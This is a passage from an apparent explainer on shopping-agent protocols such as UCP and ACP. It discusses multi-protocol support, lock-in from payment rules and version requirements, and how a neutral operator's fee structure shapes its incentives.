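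Agents and shops can also support several protocols at once, as Stripe and Meta do by helping to run both UCP and ACP. This makes it easier to leave a protocol that becomes unfair, but it adds back some of the work that a common standard saves. Payment rules can make switching harder. A merchant that has built its checkout for Alexa+ can reuse most of it with other agents, but Amazon requires merchants to support at least one of its own two payment methods, which won't work elsewhere. UCP requires versions to match exactly and lets each business decide when to drop an old one, so a small agent company that falls behind on updates may lose access to shops without anybody deciding to exclude it.

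A neutral operator that sells neither goods nor advertising could run the validator and hold the offers. It would have less reason to misuse the offers it saw, though the parties would still have to check that it followed the rules. An operator that takes 5% of the price earns $4.75 when the bicycle sells for $95 and $3.25 when it sells for $65, so it gains from rules that favour sellers. A flat fee of $4 per sale removes that incentive, but the operator would still prefer a bad deal to no deal because it is paid only when a sale happens. Each principal's own software should therefore keep the final check on the principal's limit.
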